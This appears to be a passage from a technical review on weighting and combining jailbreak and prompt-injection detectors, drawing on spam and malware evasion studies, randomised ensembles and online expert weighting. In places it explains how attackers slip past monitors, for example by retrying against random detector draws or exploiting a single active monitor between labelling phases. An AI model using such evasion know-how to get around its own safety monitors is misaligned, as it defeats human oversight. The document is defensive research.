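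The theorem of Xu and colleagues does not describe jailbreaks exactly. Their adversary shifts training examples of either class, whereas jailbreakers change only harmful inputs, after the provider has fitted the weights. The theorem also covers changes to the scores, not to the text behind them, and changing a single word may move a score a long way. *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"* (Forghani and Sadoghi, 2013) gives a counterexample to another theorem in Xu and colleagues' paper, which was meant to link robustness to changes in the scores with robustness to changes in the inputs behind them.

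### Experiments on spam and malware

Many spam filters add up weights for the words in an email. A spammer who guesses which words have the largest weights can misspell the suspicious ones or add innocent ones. Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, suggested spreading the weights more evenly, so that spammers have to change more words. One of their methods trains several linear classifiers on random subsets of the words and averages the weights. Some subsets lack the most informative words, so the classifiers trained on them give the other words more weight.

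In *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) tested this on real emails from 2007. They measured evenness on a scale from 0, when one feature has all the weight, to 1, when all weights are equal. The weights (0.625, 0, 0.375) score 0.375.

One of their experiments used 549 tests from SpamAssassin, a filter that resembles a weighted sum of detectors. SpamAssassin runs hundreds of yes-or-no tests on an email, adds up the weights of the tests that match, and compares the total with a threshold. Its developers adjust the weights by hand because they do not consider the learned ones reliable enough. The last column of the table shows the detection rate averaged over false-positive rates from 0 to 10%.

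| Source of the weights | Evenness | Detection without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, by hand | 0.601 | 97.4% |
| Logistic regression | 0.200 | 98.4% |
| SVM | 0.147 | 98.3% |
| Average of 20 SVMs, each using 30% of the tests | 0.434 | 96.8% |

The evenly spread, hand-set weights missed about one percentage point more spam in ordinary use. They held up much better than the weights from a single logistic regression or SVM when the attacker knew all the weights and changed the most influential tests first. The three did about equally well against an attacker who knew the weights only roughly, and the learned weights did better against random changes.

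The learned weights were probably uneven because only nine of the 549 tests, all from SpamAssassin's built-in text classifier, were highly informative. A pool with one strong guard model and several weak detectors would have a similar problem.

The attacker's knowledge also mattered in a second experiment, on filters that used 20,000 words as features. Against logistic regression, a fully informed attacker had to change fewer than 20 words per email to bring average detection down to 80%. An attacker with rough knowledge had to change more than 60, and one who picked words at random had to change more than 400. Training SVMs on random subsets of the words often made the weights slightly more even, but it never made the filter more robust to a fully informed attacker.

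Demontis, Melis and colleagues found a larger effect in Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps (*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, 2017). Drebin uses a linear SVM, which adds up the weights of the features an app has, such as permission to send text messages. The researchers used 10,000 features and set an upper and a lower limit on every weight, which forced the SVM to spread its weight across more of them.

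They first derived how much changing one feature can lower the score. When the absolute values of the weights sum to one, the worst-case drop per changed feature ranges from 1/d, if all d weights are equal in size, to 1, if a single feature has all the weight. This is the budget attack again, with the number of changed features as the budget.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, changing two features lowered the standard SVM's detection rate to 60%. With the limits on the weights, lowering it to 60% required changing 15 features. The largest weight had fallen from about 2.5 to 0.5, so each change could do less damage. Without an attack, the limits lowered detection only slightly. Demontis and colleagues conclude that sparsity and security conflict, since an attacker can defeat a sparse model by changing a few features.

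The gain would be smaller for a filter with ten detectors, because the weight can't be spread nearly as widely. Limits also add computation that Drebin did not need. Checking whether an app requests a permission takes little work, but every additional active monitor has to run on the input. If no weight may exceed 0.2, for example, at least five detectors must run.

Dropping features can weaken a filter even when accuracy does not change. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, note that a spam filter with a smaller dictionary may be just as accurate on ordinary email but easier to evade. They choose a subset θ of features by maximising

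G(θ) + λS(θ),

where G measures ordinary performance, S is the average number of changes an attack needs to get through, and λ sets how much security counts. Their algorithm adds or removes one feature at a time, and at each step it retrains the classifier and simulates attacks on it. A provider could score subsets of detectors in the same way, although simulating attacks on LLM detectors would take far more computation than looking up stored scores.

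### The cost of giving weak detectors more weight

Equal weights can reduce detection a lot if some detectors are weak. In the three-detector example, equal weights raise the mean squared error only from 0.575 to 0.602, but those detectors were fairly similar in quality.

This example instead uses three detectors with uncorrelated, bell-shaped scores. The average harmful score is three standard deviations above the average benign score for one detector, and one standard deviation above it for each of the other two. The table shows calculated detection rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, before and after a budget attack. The budget is measured in standard deviations of a detector's score.

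| Weights | No attack | Budget of 1 | Budget of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong detector only: (1, 0, 0) | 46% | 14% | 2% |
| Strong detector and one weak: (0.75, 0.25, 0) | 53% | 19% | 3% |
| Best weights without an attack: (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 59% | 25% | 6% |
| Equal: (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 42% | 22% | 9% |

Without an attack, a filter with equal weights catches less than the strong detector alone. It overtakes the filter with weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) only when the attacker's budget exceeds about 1.3 standard deviations, and at that budget each filter catches only about 17% of attacks. A provider that chose equal weights would lose 17 percentage points of ordinary detection to gain about three points against a strong attack.

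The strong detector alone does worse than (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) in every column, so dropping both weak detectors reduces detection with or without an attack. A provider may still accept that loss if the weak detectors take a lot of compute. The comparison depends on the detectors being uncorrelated. If the weak detectors mostly found the same content as the strong one, they would add much less.

Globerson and Roweis (2006) raise a related objection, that a penalty which spreads the weight is too generic because it ignores which features matter for the task. They instead train the classifier for the worst case in which an attacker deletes a limited number of features, and apply the method to spam and handwritten digits. For a filter, deleting a feature would mean driving one detector's score to zero.

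### Detectors whose scores fall together

The budget attack assumes that lowering one detector's score leaves the others unchanged. With similar detectors, one rewording may lower several scores at once.

Suppose an attacker has several rewriting techniques, and each unit of effort on technique k lowers detector j's score by a_kj. If the attacker spends an effort of e on the most effective technique, the combined score falls by

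e × max_k Σ_j a_kj w_j.

If each technique lowers one score by 1 per unit of effort, the result is e times the largest weight, as in the budget attack. If a single technique lowers every score by 1 per unit of effort, the result is e, as in the across-the-board attack.

In the three-detector example, detectors 1 and 2 are near-duplicates. If any technique that lowers the output of one lowers the other's equally, at no extra effort, their weights add as if they were one detector. The table uses e = 0.3.

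| Weights | Mean squared error | Fall if all three scores move separately | Fall if scores 1 and 2 move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.625, 0, 0.375) | 0.575 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.602 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.600 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

When the duplicates move together, equal weights do slightly worse than the original sparse fit because they put two-thirds of the weight on what is effectively one detector. Two active monitors weighted 0.5 each do better than three weighted equally and take less compute. The falls are similar because all three sets of weights give nearly the same gap between average harmful and benign scores and nearly the same spread in the combined score.

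The evenness scale does not capture this problem, because it gives the equal weights the highest possible score, 1, whether the detectors are independent or copies of each other. A provider could instead add up the weights in each group of detectors that fail together and check the largest total.

Two scores that correlate at 0.9 on ordinary inputs may not fall together under attack. The detectors may agree on familiar attacks for different reasons, and an attacker may find a change that affects only one of them. Detectors that rarely agree could also share a weakness that no validation attack has exposed.

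An attacker may need to defeat only one detector even when a filter combines several. Biggio and colleagues cite evidence that impostors could defeat identity checks that combine several traits, such as a face and a fingerprint, by faking just one.

### Detectors kept out of the live filter

A provider can keep a detector whose weight is zero and run it later on a sample of the traffic that the live filter passed, to look for attacks the filter missed.

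Attackers can learn about the live filter from its decisions, but a detector that never affects the response gives them no such feedback. They might still learn something if the provider suspends accounts soon after the detector raises an alarm, but less than they would from an immediate block.

Auditing takes little compute. A detector that uses 20 units of compute per input but runs on only 1% of traffic adds an average of 0.2 units per input. Reviewing the alarms may be harder. If the provider audits 100,000 passed conversations, ten of which are attacks, a detector with a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would raise about 108 alarms, eight of them true. Reviewers could read all of these and add the eight attacks, correctly labelled, to the data for the next refit.

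An audit detector is most useful if it works differently from the live ones, because an attack tuned against one probe may well get past another. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's test of seven safeguards, the guard model flagged nearly all the fluent prompts that got past both probes. A provider running only the probes could have found those attacks by auditing with the guard, though only after the model had answered.

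Defenders can also vary which detectors run. In *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli studied adding randomness to the decision so that attackers know less about it. They later wrote that their model relied on unrealistic assumptions and gave no clear conclusions. For malware detection, Rashid and Such (2022) built StratDef, which keeps changing the models it uses and chooses them partly so that an attack on one is less likely to work on another.

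Randomness is a weaker defence against attackers who can retry. Suppose an attack gets past three of the ten sets of detectors that a provider might draw. It then has a 30% chance of passing on each attempt and, if each draw is independent, a 97% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The provider could limit retries against different sets by keeping the same set for each account, but an attacker might open more accounts. As with BAGEL, all the detectors would also have to stay available.

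### Which attack is closer to a jailbreak

The budget attack suits spam and malware fairly well. A spammer can change one word without affecting the other features, and the number of changed words is a reasonable measure of effort. A jailbreaker also changes text, but the features in a combined filter are detector scores, which the jailbreaker cannot lower directly. Any rewording may change several scores.

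The across-the-board attack does not fit well either, because detectors can react very differently to the same text. The guard model and the probes did so in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, and a budget attack describes that result better. LLM judges tended to miss the same actions in Yang's tests, so they behave more like a single detector.

The most plausible model is therefore in between, with detectors of the same kind tending to fail together and detectors of different kinds failing more independently. This is an inference, because nobody had adapted the actions in Yang's tests to the checks, and neither study measured how far the scores in a weighted sum fall under attack. If the inference is right, a provider should spread weight across different kinds of detector, and would gain little robustness from running several of the same kind.

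A fixed budget is also a simplification, since a jailbreaker can keep trying. Evenly spread weights may then increase the number of attempts an attack takes without preventing it. In the Android experiments, attackers who changed many features could give malware almost the same Drebin features as benign apps, and Demontis and colleagues point out that no learning algorithm can then separate the two.

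A provider can estimate a_kj for its own detectors by running an automated attack against each one separately, keeping only the rewordings that still get a harmful answer, and scoring every original and reworded prompt with the whole pool. The estimate is the average fall in each detector's score divided by the number of attempts, with one row for each attack. If an attack on one probe lowers the other probes' scores but not a judge's, the provider can treat the probes as one group. If an attack lowers every detector's score to the benign level, no choice of weights will stop it.

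## Choosing weights for changing or worst-case attacks

Since a provider cannot collect future attacks, it may want weights that depend less on which attacks happened to be common in its validation data.

### Leaving out one attack family at a time

Ordinary validation splits the attacks at random, so the same families appear in both the fitting data and the test data. Leave-one-family-out validation removes this overlap. For each family, the provider:

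1. removes all of that family's attacks from the fitting data;
2. chooses detectors and weights on the other families, and sets the threshold on benign traffic as usual;
3. measures the detection rate on the family it removed.

In the earlier example based on Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a fit on nonsense suffixes kept only the likelihood filter. If the provider had left the fluent prompts out of the fit and then tested on them, it would have seen a detection rate of zero before any attacker switched to them.

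*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) measured how much a random split can overstate detection. A small classifier trained on synthetic prompts correctly classified every prompt in a randomly held-out tenth of the training data. On a test set in which most attacks belonged to three types withheld from training, its accuracy was 75.5%, not far above the 66% it would have scored by flagging everything. The random split was easy partly because 70% of its test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

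Other tests found much smaller drops. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) left out each of five jailbreak types in turn and still caught 92% to 100% of the missing type. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports 99.98% on average for four unseen families of attacks that try to extract a developer's hidden instructions.

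The result depends on how similar the remaining families are. Three of the five types that Hawkins and colleagues used belong to one group, prompts that claim special privileges, so similar prompts stayed in the training data when one of these types was left out. The lowest rate, 92%, was for appeals to ethics, the most distinct type. Fomin's probe correctly classified 71% of harmful requests when training left out one dataset of them at a time, and 45% when it left out the whole category. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, the same change lowered the share classified correctly by only about one percentage point. A provider should therefore leave out closely related families together.

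These researchers kept the attack families out of the detectors' own training. A provider that uses ready-made detectors may not know what they were trained on, so it can only keep a family out of the data used to fit the weights. Akhi's classifier caught 18% of 300 attacks disguised by encodings such as base64. ProtectAI v2, a published detector, caught all 300, probably because its training had covered such attacks. Akhi's classifier caught every attack of two types it had been trained on, while ProtectAI v2 caught about 80% of them. Fitting the weights on those two types could well drop ProtectAI v2 from the filter. Testing on the disguised attacks would expose that mistake, but it would not show how ProtectAI v2 handles an attack type that is new to it.

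The number of families also limits what the provider can learn. *Beyond AUROC* tests detectors on twelve jailbreak families, so leaving out one family at a time gives only twelve scores, however many prompts each family contains. If a thirteenth family came from the same source as the others, it would have about a 1 in 13 chance of being harder to detect than all twelve. Attackers who search for a weakness will find a harder family more often than that. Fomin warns that leaving out datasets does not measure robustness to adaptive attackers.

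Prompts within a family can be too alike as well. *Beyond AUROC* found that all the prompts in one public collection of suffix attacks made the same underlying request, so a detector might recognise the request instead of the attack. The researchers built a replacement set with 850 different requests.

The provider can use left-out scores to decide how many detectors to run, for example by adding detectors until the lowest score stops improving. It should then expect slightly worse results on new families, because it picked the set that did best on the left-out families.

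### Maximising detection on the worst family

If the provider has attacks from several families but does not know which will be common, it can choose weights for the family it detects worst. Suppose three detectors, each at the same false-positive limit, have these detection rates:

| Detector | Family one | Family two | Average if 90% of attacks are in family one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
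| B | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.545 |

Maximising average detection picks A alone. If attackers then switch to family two, detection falls to 0.20.

Suppose the provider instead draws one detector at random for each input, A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. It catches

0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p of family one, and

0.2p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.6p of family two.

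Increasing p raises one rate and lowers the other, so the lower of the two is highest when they are equal. They are equal at p = 5/12, where the filter catches 55% of each family.

Adding C would not help, so it gets no weight even though its worst-case rate, 0.50, is the best of any single detector. If attackers split evenly between the families, A and B each catch 0.55 of attacks and C catches 0.525. No random draw among the three can beat 0.55 on that mix, so none can exceed 0.55 on both families.

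This protection lowers the catch rate if attackers do not switch. On the original mix, the random draw catches 0.55 of attacks and A alone catches 0.83. A alone remains the better choice until more than half of attacks are in family two.

For any number of detectors and families, let D_jk be detector j's detection rate on family k and p_j the probability of drawing it. The provider maximises v subject to

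Σ_j p_j D_jk ≥ v for every family k, with p_j ≥ 0 and Σ_j p_j = 1.

This is a linear program because the objective and all the constraints are linear. With K families, it has K + 1 constraints, not counting the requirement that probabilities be non-negative. Such a program always has an optimum at a corner of the allowed region, where at most K + 1 variables are non-zero. One of them is v, so at most K detectors have a positive probability.

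With two families, two detectors are therefore enough, however large the pool, and the other detectors get zero weight without any sparsity penalty. Other optima may use more detectors, for example by splitting a probability between two identical ones. A solver that moves from corner to corner, such as the simplex method, returns a sparse solution. The limit doesn't reduce the number of detectors when there are more families than detectors, as with a provider that has ten detectors and faces the twelve families in *Beyond AUROC*.

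The optimum can use far fewer detectors than the limit allows. Fomin tested four detectors on several categories of attack, five of which all four could process:

| Attack category | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard | Llama as a judge | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% | 69.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% | 71.2% |
| Indirect injection | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% | 66.7% |
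| Extraction of hidden information | 100.0% | 15.2% | 31.8% | 79.2% |
| Mixed | 54.5% | 38.8% | 73.8% | 83.3% |
| Benign inputs flagged | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

If 90% of the validation attacks were harmful requests and the rest indirect injections, choosing weights by average detection rate would select Llama Guard. Maximising the worst-case rate selects the probe alone. The probe's lowest rate is 66.7%, on indirect injection, and every other detector does worse there, so drawing another detector would only lower that rate. This comparison favours the probe because the detectors have different false-positive rates. But at a higher threshold, where the probe flagged 3.7% of benign inputs, its lowest rate was 53.1%, again on indirect injection and still above the other three detectors' rates there.

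The answer also depends on how the provider divides attacks into families. The probe caught 91% of one dataset of harmful requests and 43% of the other. If the datasets counted as separate families, the second would become the worst, and the provider would need to give some probability to a detector that catches more of it, such as Llama Guard.

Chance can also make a small attack family look like the worst one. Akhi had only eight multilingual attacks, so each one changes that family's detection rate by 12.5 percentage points, and a single miss could shift much of the weight. The provider can merge small families or collect more examples before fitting the weights.

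Worst-family weighting protects only against a change in the mix of known families. When Fomin gave each attack category equal weight in training, accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 0.8 percentage points.

### A random draw is not a weighted sum

The calculation above holds when the filter draws one detector at random for each input. The filter's detection and false-positive rates are then exactly the averages of the detectors' rates, weighted by the probability of drawing each detector. If every detector has a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%, the filter does too, whatever the probabilities.

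A weighted sum with a threshold behaves differently. Suppose A and B output only yes or no, and the provider uses 5/12 and 7/12 as their weights in a sum. With a threshold of 0.5, an alarm from B is enough to flag an input, but an alarm from A alone is not. The filter therefore makes the same decisions as B and catches 30% of family one instead of 55%.

With a threshold of 0.4, an alarm from either detector is enough to flag an input, so the sum acts as a veto. The filter catches at least 90% of attacks from family one and 80% from family two, but it also flags every harmless input that either detector flags by mistake.

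A provider that wants a weighted sum should therefore compare sets of monitors and weights directly by their lowest detection rate on any family at the required false-positive rate. The linear-programming result does not limit how many monitors the best weighted sum needs.

A random draw runs only one detector per input, so it can take less compute than a sum, but all the detectors have to stay available, as in BAGEL.

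### Random choice against attackers who adapt

In the two-family example, attackers choose a family but do not tailor each attack to the detectors. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) analyses a stronger attacker, who picks the most effective change to each input. This attacker knows the classifiers and the probability of drawing each one, but not which one the defender will draw.

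Let η_1 and η_2 be the error rates of two classifiers under attack. Let R be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier, but no single change fools both. If R is larger than the difference between η_1 and η_2, the best choice is to draw each classifier half the time, which gives an error rate of

(η_1 + η_2 − R) / 2.

Otherwise, the defender does at least as well by always using the better classifier. Suppose the classifiers have error rates of 40% and 50%. If R is 30%, the random draw reduces the error rate to 30%. If R is 5%, the defender should use the first classifier alone and accept its 40% error rate.

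Equal probabilities are best because, on the inputs counted in R, the attacker has to guess which classifier will run, and unequal probabilities make that guess easier. The earlier example had probabilities of 5/12 and 7/12 because its attackers could only choose between two families and could not tailor each input.

With more classifiers, sort them so that η_1 is the smallest error rate. No random draw can then have an error rate below the smallest of

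η_1, η_2/2, η_3/3, …

For error rates of 40%, 50% and 90%, these values are 40%, 25% and 30%. The limit is therefore 25%, and the weak third classifier does not lower it. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that real gains are harder to get because a change that fools one classifier often fools another.

They tested random draws on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Under attack, one small network trained to resist such attacks classified 42.0% of pictures correctly. Drawing one of four networks at random raised this to 46.4%, compared with 46.3% for a different ensemble that ran all four of its networks on every picture. The random draw used a quarter of the compute for about the same accuracy. In another test, with five networks, the best probabilities were a quarter for each of four networks and zero for the fifth, again without a sparsity penalty.

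Dbouk and Shanbhag find these probabilities by attacking the current random draw, counting how often each classifier fails, and moving probability away from those that fail most. They then project the result onto the simplex, the same operation that produced zeros in the convex fits described earlier, and repeat. The method reaches the optimum only if the attack procedure always finds the most damaging change. A provider could use automated jailbreaks as the attack procedure, but could not be sure that they find the worst attack.

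Randomised defences have failed before, despite theoretical support for them. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) argued that a random mixture of classifiers can outperform any deterministic classifier in the worst case. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) added that neither side gains from moving second when both can randomise. But researchers later broke the practical defence from the 2020 study, which chose between two classifiers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Attacks on the second classifier always succeeded, so under Dbouk and Shanbhag's limit the mixture could not improve on the first classifier alone.

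There is less evidence for language models. The survey *Guardians and Offenders* (2025) describes a 2023 defence that reduced attack success from 37.5% to 0% by randomly choosing one of several LLMs to answer each prompt. That defence randomises the models that answer, not the detectors, so it is only indirect evidence about filters.

The image results probably overstate what a randomised filter would gain. The attackers in those tests could make only tiny changes to a picture, whereas a jailbreaker can rewrite the whole prompt and try again against a new random draw. The detectors also need to be similarly robust. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, randomly using a probe instead of the guard on some inputs would have let through more of the fluent prompts.

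### Updating weights online

A provider can also change the weights as labels arrive. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024), in *AEGIS*, applied a standard method for this, called exponential or multiplicative weights, to guard models at NVIDIA. It treats each of K detectors as an expert:

1. Each expert starts with a weight of 1.
2. For each input, the system draws one expert with probability proportional to its weight and uses that expert's verdict.
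3. Once it receives the correct label, the system multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−η × loss), where the loss measures that expert's error and η sets how fast the weights change.

With η = 0.05 and a loss of 1 per mistake, an expert that has made 100 more mistakes than another has 0.7% of the other's weight.

Regret is the system's expected total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert, chosen in hindsight. With K experts and T inputs, regret grows at most in proportion to √(T log K), whatever order the inputs arrive in. For five experts and 10,000 inputs, the bound is about 127, ignoring constant factors, or about 1.3 extra mistakes per 100 inputs. Regret per input shrinks towards zero as T grows.

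Low regret also gives some worst-case protection. In the example with detectors A, B and C, if a share s of attacks is in family one, A catches 0.2 + 0.7s of attacks and B catches 0.8 − 0.5s. For any s, the better of the two catches at least 0.55. A system with low regret on attacks would approach a catch rate of 0.55 or more for any mix, and the provider wouldn't have to define the families.

Ghosh and colleagues tested AEGIS on an OpenAI moderation dataset, giving it one prompt at a time and using GPT-4 to supply the labels. The experts were guard models they had fine-tuned, two based on Llama Guard and one on a larger NVIDIA model. The system's performance approached that of the best expert. They note that the standard method can be slow to switch away from an expert that starts doing badly, so they also tried adding random noise to the weights, which makes switching easier. Averaged over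 20 trials, this version's performance also approached that of the best expert.

The prompts came from a fixed dataset, so nobody was adapting to the system. Ghosh and colleagues left it to future work to test whether AEGIS reduces attacks, but they did test individual experts on 30 jailbreaks written by an attacking LLM. One fine-tuned version of Llama Guard missed a third of them, and the fine-tuned NVIDIA model missed none.

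They also consider it infeasible to run every expert on all traffic. They propose short phases in which all the experts run and the system receives labels, separated by much longer phases in which only the best expert runs, so the filter would have only one active monitor most of the time. An attacker who switched styles just after a labelling phase would have until the next one to exploit that monitor's weaknesses.

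NVIDIA's later work in this line focuses on single models. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 34,248 samples and guard models trained on it, and does not list online weighting among its contributions or plans. It uses a vote of three LLMs, but only to label training data. *Opir* (2026), which compares safety classifiers, describes the two projects in similar terms. The more recent *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) is a single 4-billion-parameter model that checks prompts, images and replies in 12 languages.

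### What the regret guarantee leaves out

The best single expert can be a low standard. Suppose the first 5,000 attacks all come from family one and the next 5,000 all come from family two. A and B would each catch 55% overall, while switching from A to B after the first 5,000 would catch 85%. A combination of detectors may also do better than any one of them. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) gives regret guarantees for learning a weighted majority vote, but the method requires solving an optimisation problem that could become too complex with many experts.

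Regret also compares experts only on the inputs that arrived. Attackers might have sent different inputs if the filter had been different, a problem performative prediction describes.

Counting all errors equally can favour a useless detector. If one input in 1,000 is harmful, 10,000 inputs contain about ten attacks. A detector that never flags anything makes about ten errors, while one that catches eight of the ten attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of benign inputs makes about twelve. The provider can avoid this by fixing each detector's threshold on benign traffic and updating the weights only on labelled attacks. But T is then the number of labelled attacks, which are scarce. With 500 attacks and five detectors, √(T log K) is about 28, or nearly six extra misses per 100 attacks, ignoring constant factors.

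The system also needs labels for attacks that got through, which the provider will lack unless it audits some of the traffic the filter passed. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studies how having few labels affects a system that is learning which LLM should answer each prompt. If only m of T rounds get feedback, the paper's bound on regret grows as T/√m. With 10,000 rounds and 100 labels, the bound is ten times as large as with a label every round. If each label covers only the chosen LLM, the bound grows by a further factor of √K, where K is the number of LLMs. These results assume that errors are independent from round to round, which would not hold with adaptive attackers.

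Choosing which inputs to label can reduce the number of labels needed. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) found in simulations that a system that requested relatively few labels had only slightly higher regret than one that collected them all. The simulations ran for 50,000 rounds and were easier than the worst case.

Running fewer detectors slows learning as well, because the system cannot score a detector that did not run. Seldin, Bartlett and Crammer (2013), in *Advice-Efficient Prediction with Expert Advice*, allow only M of N experts to run in each round. Their method draws one expert by weight and uses its verdict, then runs M − 1 others at random to see how they would have done. It scales up each observed loss to make up for the rounds in which that expert did not run. Regret is at most

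2√((N/M) T ln N).

For ten detectors and 10,000 labelled inputs, this gives:

| Detectors run per input | Limit on regret | Extra mistakes per 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 303 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 429 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 679 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 960 | 9.6 |

Running two detectors instead of ten cuts the number of detector runs by 80% and multiplies the worst-case limit on regret by about 2.2. Actual regret may be much lower.

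Online weights never reach zero, because each update multiplies a positive weight by a positive number. The provider can remove a detector whose weight becomes tiny, but that detector then cannot regain influence if the kind of attack it catches comes back. Running it in occasional random checks instead lets it regain influence and adds little computation.

No choice of weights helps when every detector misses an attack. Regret is zero because the best detector misses it too, so the provider has to change the detectors. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) argues for this after testing a version of Llama Guard that blocked 72% of plain unsafe prompts but did substantially worse when the researchers disguised them as jailbreaks. A few new training examples can be enough. When Akhi added 24 attacks from two of the withheld types, the classifier's score on a test subset rose from 66.7% to 96.5%.
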